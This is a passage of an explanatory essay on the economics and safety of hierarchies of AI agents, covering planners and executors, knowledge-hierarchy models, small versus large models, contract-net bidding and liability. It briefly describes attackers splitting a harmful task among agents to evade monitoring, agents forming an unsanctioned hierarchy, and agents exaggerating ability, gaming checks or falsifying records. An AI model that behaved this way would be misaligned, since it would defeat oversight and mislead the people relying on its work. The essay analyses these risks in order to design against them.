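A hierarchy is easiest to justify when the alternative is a large team of peers. If 200 agents agree among themselves how to divide the contracts, the lawyer has no single plan to read and no particular agent to correct. The lawyer also has a harder time limiting permissions, since any agent might end up reading any contract.

Being unable to follow the lower layers may also matter less than it seems. The 200 executors read about 6 million tokens of contracts, more than any lawyer could follow under any arrangement. A hierarchy at least sorts the work by contract. If the system keeps each executor's full record, the lawyer can pick a few contracts and see exactly what the executors did. Sampling would be harder with a single agent's enormous history.

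However, a hierarchy depends heavily on one agent. A faulty planner affects all 200 contracts, rather than the one that a faulty executor would affect, and the lawyer would have to notice the problem from a report the planner wrote. Extra layers also add the control loss that Williamson described. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes more generally that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. In an incident known as GTG-1002, attackers divided a harmful operation among agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise it. An executor that would refuse a whole task may accept a part that looks harmless.

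A hierarchy also benefits a principal only if the principal set it up and can see it. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently in July 2026 organised themselves into a hierarchy.

There is little direct evidence on whether hierarchies behave more or less responsibly than flat teams. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the two on a third task, in which agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients. Some requests were ordinary, such as managing a car plant's waste, and others were unethical, such as getting around sanctions. The flat team had eleven agents, and the hierarchy had twelve, with a partner that delegated through four managers. A judging model rated the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7.

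The clearest differences from a single agent were with Opus 4.1 and, to a lesser extent, Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.7, under instructions that put business first, the researchers analysed the ratings in three ways because much of the single agent's data was missing:

| Analysis | Flat team compared with one agent | Hierarchy compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| All runs with a rating | −0.81 | −0.95 |
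| Only the four clients with complete data | −0.68 | −0.51 |
| All proposals, rated by a smaller judge | −0.74 | −1.22 |

Both kinds of team did worse than a single agent in all three analyses, but the hierarchy did worse than the flat team in only two. With Sonnet 4.6, the single agent produced no proposal in up to 124 of 150 runs under these instructions, and the researchers excluded those runs. If some of those runs were refusals to help with an unethical request, the comparison omits the single agent's most responsible behaviour.

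The study of consulting teams also suggests a possible remedy for a bad planner. The researchers added an ethics lead that had authority over the team but sat outside the normal chain of delegation, so its assignment didn't come from the partner or the managers. With Opus 4.1, this raised the team's ethics rating above the single agent's. A legal department could do the same by giving a separate agent the lawyer's original request and access to all the contracts, and having it report directly to the lawyer.

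## Specialisation by size in an economy of agents

In the contract review, all the agents work for one legal department, which can choose the size of each. If many companies owned agents and sold the agents' services to one another, no single party would choose the size of every agent. Large planners and small executors would become the norm only if owners did better with them than with some other mix of sizes.

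### Workers and experts

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano modelled how such a division of labour can arise among people. Workers in his model meet problems of varying difficulty. They solve the common ones themselves and pass the rest up to an expert, who spends no time on routine work.

Suppose each worker meets one problem per unit of time and solves a share $F$ of them. If every question takes an expert $h$ units of time, $n$ workers fill the expert's time when $n\,h\,(1-F) = 1$, so one expert can support:

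$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-F)}$$

With $F$ at 0.9 and $h$ at 0.2, that is 50 workers. The number is very sensitive to how good the workers are:

| Share of problems workers solve | Workers per expert, $h = 0.2$ | Workers per expert, $h = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 90% | 50 | 200 |
| 95% | 100 | 400 |
| 99% | 500 | 2,000 |

If small models handle 95% of tasks without help instead of 90%, they ask half as many questions, so each large model can support twice as many of them. A cheaper small model that is no better doesn't change that number, because the formula doesn't include price. For AI agents, 50 is also a ratio of small models to large ones and not a limit on the total, since a company can run as many copies of the large model as it wants to pay for.

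Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on price. If a small model's attempt costs a fraction $c$ of what the large model would charge to do the whole task, the average cost per task, as a fraction of that charge, is $c + h(1-F)$. Haiku 5.5 costs an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2, so with these two models the average is about 3% of the cost of using the large model for everything. The large model accounts for 62% of the spending, although it is one agent in 51.

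Hierarchies do seem to make people more productive. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimate that working in hierarchies raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%. They calculated this figure using their model, so it depends on the model being right, though they found that lawyers' earnings and organisation generally fit the model's predictions.

In Garicano's model, however, the expert handles exceptions rather than planning the work. Nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone tries it, and experts can't write out a plan in advance. Work starts at the bottom, and only the problems that can't be solved there go up to experts, as in a cascade or in Anthropic's arrangement with an advisor. The model is therefore a good argument for keeping a large agent on call, but is little help in deciding whether a large agent should divide the work.

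It also assumes that workers know when they have failed. As in the cascade example, unnoticed failures look like savings. If small agents notice only half of their failures, the expert appears able to support 100 agents instead of 50.

### One AI model or several

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) added AI to this model. Firms can rent computing power and turn it into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. If the AI's knowledge is about equal to a typical worker's, firms use it for routine work and some people move up into solving harder problems. If its knowledge is equal to an expert's, firms use it to answer questions and some people move down into routine work.

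No firm in this economy uses AI in both layers, because an AI expert could solve exactly the same problems as an AI worker. A hierarchy of agents therefore needs at least two models that differ in knowledge. Ide and Talamàs also show that if several models need similar amounts of computing power, firms use only the best one. Firms may also use a weaker model if it needs much less computing power, as Haiku presumably does.

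However, a small model can be so cheap that the large one becomes unnecessary. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than agents can do, which favours whichever arrangement solves the most problems for the money. Take the earlier values, with a large model that solves everything at 80 times the small model's price. These are the results for the amount of money that buys one solution from the large model:

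| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Large model alone | 1 |
| Small workers with a large expert | 31 |
| Small workers that drop what they can't solve | 72 |

By this measure, the expert is worth paying for only if the small model costs more than $Fh$, or 18%, of the large model's price. Otherwise it's better to drop a hard problem and try an easier one. The legal department can't do that, because it needs an answer for each of its 200 contracts. The economic model therefore predicts a mix of sizes mainly where the list of tasks is fixed and failures matter.

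Models can also differ in what they know rather than how much they know. *The Turing Valley* (2024) studies hierarchies with two kinds of knowledge, in which neither agent knows more overall. Passing problems on then has extra benefits, because the first agent filters out the problems it can solve, and the two together may solve problems that neither could solve alone. The paper is about people and AI, but its mathematics can equally describe two AI models. Such models would specialise by subject, and there would be no reason for the agent at the top to be larger.

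### The case for small specialists

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) predicts that small models will handle most of the work in agent systems. It calls a model small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

Their main argument is that agents use only a narrow part of what a large model can do. A developer takes a model that can write sonnets and discuss history and uses long prompts to restrict it to filling in one form. A small model trained to fill in that form should do as well. It may be more reliable, since software has to read the output and a model that has learned only one format is less likely to slip into another.

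The economic argument is that a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less waiting time, energy and computation to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Retraining it for a new job takes a few hours on a graphics processor. The training data can come from the agent system itself. A developer records the calls to the large model, removes private information, groups similar calls, and trains a small model on each group. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for each model.

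To estimate how far this could go, Belcak and colleagues went through three open-source agent systems. The last column adds what each would save if all calls cost the same and the small model were 20 times cheaper:

| System | Purpose | Calls a small model could handle | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company | 60% | 57% |
| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | 40% | 38% |
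| Cradle | Operates programs through the screen | 70% | 67% |

The percentages are judgements, because the researchers didn't replace any calls with small models and measure the results. In MetaGPT, for example, they thought small models could write routine code and fill in templates, but not yet design the architecture or debug reliably. Those harder calls are probably also longer, which would make the savings smaller.

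The paper includes two designs. In one, a large model directs small ones. In the other, ordinary software controls the sequence of steps, so there is no large planner and every model can be small. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also treats small models as the default and large ones as a fallback for hard reasoning, safety-critical judgements and very long documents. If this is right, small executors will be common, but large planners might not be.

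### Replies to the case for small models

One objection is that large models understand language better, even on narrow tasks. Ide and Talamàs cite comparisons in which ChatGPT did better on financial tasks than BloombergGPT, a model trained on financial data, and GPT-4 beat specialised medical models. Those comparisons date from 2023 and covered whole fields, whereas Belcak and colleagues are concerned with single subtasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that dividing a task well makes each part so simple that broad understanding hardly matters.

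The 1.7B search executor described earlier supports them, but its job was easy because another agent had done the hard part. Cai and colleagues told the planner never to pass the original question to the executor.

A specialised model also needs enough work to justify its cost. If a small model is 20 times cheaper per request when fully used but has work only 5% of the time, each request costs as much as one to a fully used large model. Belcak and colleagues accept that this could cancel the savings, depending on the case. A small general model avoids the problem because thousands of customers can share it. Companies such as Anthropic already sell such models, so executors may end up cheap without being specialised.

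Falling prices are a more serious problem for the argument for small models. In the contract review, replacing Fable with Haiku as the executor saved about \$55. If the prices of both models fell a hundredfold, Haiku would still be 80 times cheaper, but the saving would be only about 55 cents. A missed clause would cost as much as before, so a much smaller risk of error would justify using the large model. A company that processed a hundred times as many documents at the lower prices would still save as much in total, but the risk on each document would no longer be worth taking.

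A single model can also act as both large and small if users vary its reasoning effort. This works well for tasks in which the model mostly thinks and writes, but helps much less with reading. Fable costs 28 cents per contract, of which 24 cents is for the text it reads, so lowering its effort can save at most 4 cents unless it also reads less of the contract.

Some large teams of 2026, such as Anthropic's 1,000 agents, ran on one model throughout. By Ide and Talamàs's reasoning, such a hierarchy has no purpose, since the lead has no knowledge that its helpers lack. But there were other reasons to divide the work, including speed and fresh context windows. When a theorem was too hard for a few helpers, the lead assigned more of them instead of passing it to a better model. The Fermat run is good evidence that a hierarchy can work without differences in size, but it had no mixed team for comparison,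 so it doesn't show whether using one size was the cheapest choice.

### Hiring an agent or directing one

One company can own a whole hierarchy of large and small agents, or a planner can buy answers from agents that belong to others. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) shows that the same division between workers and experts can arise inside firms or through markets for consulting and referrals.

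In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase explained why some work is bought on a market and some is directed inside a firm. Buying on a market has costs beyond the price, such as finding a seller, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Directing people inside a firm avoids many of these costs but becomes harder as the firm grows. A firm should therefore expand until directing one more task costs as much as buying it.

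Negotiating with an outside agent over a small subtask can cost much more than the work itself. Suppose the legal department's planner runs on Fable and looks for an outside agent to read a single contract. If the planner reads 2,000 tokens of offers and writes 300 tokens in reply, the negotiation costs 2.8 cents, eight times what it costs to have Haiku read the contract. Negotiating once for all 200 contracts would make the cost per contract trivial. This suggests that agents with different owners would trade large pieces of work, and that each seller would direct its own executors in doing them.

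A specialist might still be worth buying. A legal department with 200 contracts can't collect the 10,000 examples that Belcak and colleagues recommend for training a small model, because at one example per contract it would need 50 reviews of that size. A company that reads contracts for many legal departments could collect enough examples and keep the model in regular use.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that AI may remove much of what limits the size of firms. People communicate slowly and many dislike work, while agents can exchange information almost instantly and developers can try to design them not to shirk. They describe an economic model in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones active in many industries.

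That conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. Agents can send messages quickly, but they often leave out what the receiver needs, as the earlier evidence on hand-overs shows. They also lower the cost of using markets, because they can compare hundreds of offers and negotiate at any hour. By Coase's argument, firms grow only if the cost of directing work falls more than the cost of buying it, and nobody has yet measured both for AI agents.

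### The Contract Net

Computer scientists worked out how machines could contract out tasks to one another long before language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers, called nodes, that distribute tasks by negotiation. A node with a task to give out is the task's manager, and a node that carries it out is a contractor.

Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power, and others can process data but have no sensors. A processing node needs sensor data from its area, and gets it in four steps:

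1. It announces the task. The message briefly describes the task, says who may bid (nodes with a sensor in area A), lists what a bid must contain (the node's position and its sensors), and sets a deadline.
2. Sensor nodes bid. Each one ranks the announcements it has received by distance, waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline in case a closer one appears, and then sends its position and a list of its sensors.
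3. The manager awards contracts. It chooses a set of bidders that covers the area with a suitable variety of sensors, and tells each winner which sensors to use.
4. The contractors report. They can send partial results along the way and a final report at the end, and the manager can cancel a contract at any time.

Managers and contractors choose each other. Sensor nodes favour a nearby manager, while the manager tries to select contractors that are spread out. If a contractor breaks down, its manager detects the failure and announces the task again.

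No node in Smith's network is permanently a manager or a contractor. A contractor can split its task and hire others, which makes it their manager, so negotiation produces a hierarchy with as many layers as the work needs. *Dr. AGENTONOMICS* (2026), by contrast, predicts that specialised agents will coordinate by negotiation instead of hierarchy. Smith's traffic example even has powerful managers and weak contractors, but that division comes from the hardware. The weak nodes win the work because they have the sensors.

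Smith recognised that negotiation can add too much overhead. The protocol suits large, fairly independent tasks. A manager that already knows the right node can send it a contract without bidding, and the node may refuse. Today's planners mostly assign tasks directly too, but their executors can seldom refuse.

The original protocol doesn't specify how much to bid. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, suggests that agents bid their marginal cost, the amount by which a new task would raise their total cost:

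$$\text{bid} = c(\text{current tasks} + \text{new task}) - c(\text{current tasks})$$

An executor that has already read a 30,000-token master agreement could then outbid one that hasn't. At Haiku's prices, reading another contract of the same length would cost it about 0.33 cents with the agreement in the cache, compared with 0.6 cents for an agent that has to read both. Bidding gets the contract to the agent with the most useful history, so the planner doesn't need to know which agents have read what.

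Actual bids may be higher. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. To get competitive bids, a buyer would need enough unconnected sellers and perhaps a way to detect when they are keeping prices high.

### Can a buyer trust a bid?

Smith designed the protocol for nodes that cooperate, so a sensor node has no reason to claim sensors it lacks. When agents have different owners, an agent can win a sale by exaggerating what it can do, and *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes networks in which agents bid according to how they assess their own ability.

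Even if every agent bid honestly, the winning bid would tend to overstate that agent's chance of success. Suppose ten agents each solve 70% of a certain kind of task, but their estimates of their own success are off by about 10 points in either direction. If the planner picks the agent with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be about 85%, but the agent will still solve only 70% of the tasks. More bidders make this worse, because the planner is then more likely to find one that badly overrates itself.

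Payment by results is a partial solution. Suppose an agent with costs $c$ receives $w$ if its work passes a check and loses a deposit $d$ if it fails. Bidding is profitable only if its true chance of success $q$ satisfies:

$$q > \frac{c + d}{w + d}$$

If a task costs an agent 0.5 cents to attempt, pays 2 cents on success and requires no deposit, the agent profits from bidding when it succeeds more than 25% of the time. A deposit of 4 cents, forfeited on failure, raises that threshold to 75%, which gives weak agents a reason not to bid. But the deposit works only if the check is reliable. An agent that answers "not found" for every contract without reading any would pass most checks and keep its deposits.

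An agent's record of past work can help when a single result is hard to check. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, argue that a good reputation would be worth more to an agent than the gain from cheating once. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes storing proof of each agent's performance on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.

Hadfield and Koh are more cautious. Without good infrastructure, agents might erase or falsify their records, and theoretical work suggests that cooperation among long-lived agents then breaks down. Reliable records may also lead buyers to all choose the few agents with long histories and never try a better newcomer.

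A buyer sees an agent's answers but not the model that wrote them, so a seller could build a reputation with a large model and then switch to a small one while charging the same price. Nobody would notice on easy contracts. A permanent record of the agent's name wouldn't prevent this, so the record would also have to identify the model used for each job.

### Who pays for a missed clause

When agents have different owners, a mistake can also lead to a dispute. For example, the legal department's planner might hire an outside agent, which hires a second agent that misses a consent clause. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to hold someone accountable for such a mistake.

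One way to assign liability for what agents do is to register each agent to a person or company that is liable for all its actions. But courts seldom hold people liable for what they couldn't foresee or control, and users increasingly give agents broad instructions without knowing how the agents will carry them out. The alternative is to treat an agent somewhat like a corporation, which can be sued in its own name. The agent would then need its own assets that a court could seize.

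Liability would affect which size of model is profitable. In the earlier cost example, small readers stopped being worthwhile at about one extra \$1,000 miss per 4,000 contracts. A seller that has to pay for misses at that rate must add 25 cents per contract to the small reader's price, which is about 70 times what the reading costs and removes nearly all of the saving over Fable. If the seller can avoid paying, the small reader looks cheaper than it is because the buyer bears the cost of misses. Weak liability rules would therefore lead to more small executors than are worth having.

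Hiring several sellers doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, because they may all use the same model and share its mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could happen across a whole economy.

### Who controls the planners

The owner of a good planner or expert could become very powerful. In Garicano's model, an agent that works alone and learns to solve one more problem in every 100 produces an extra 1% of a task per unit of time. An expert with 50 workers that learns the same produces an extra half a task, because it can use the knowledge to help all of them. Buyers should therefore pay far more for improvements at the top of the hierarchy than at the bottom.

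Small executors have little bargaining power. If many sellers run similar small models, a planner can replace any of them, and competition pushes their prices down towards cost. The planner also has a record of every instruction and report, which is the data Belcak and colleagues recommend for training small models. With enough of these records, the planner's owner could train its own executor and stop buying. Hadfield and Koh describe a broader feedback loop in which a firm's agents produce data that improves all its agents, so the largest firm keeps getting further ahead.

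Competition between planners could prevent this. Ide and Talamàs cite a survey in which most large companies designed their software so that switching models required only a very small change. If several companies sell planners of similar quality, none can charge much more than its costs. The danger is greater if one planner is clearly the best, or if customers can't take their records when they leave.

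A dominant planner would also control which ideas other agents can pursue. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that in a single hierarchy, a cautious manager might reject an unusual hypothesis before anyone could develop it, whereas independent teams would give it more than one chance. Cursor's experience suggests that independence also has a drawback, since planners that worked separately made conflicting decisions about the same program.

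Differences between agents could also increase inequality among their users. Tomašev and colleagues cite early experiments in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for the people they represented. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. Ideally, nobody would then prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But a user whose agent was better at bidding could still get more for the same amount.
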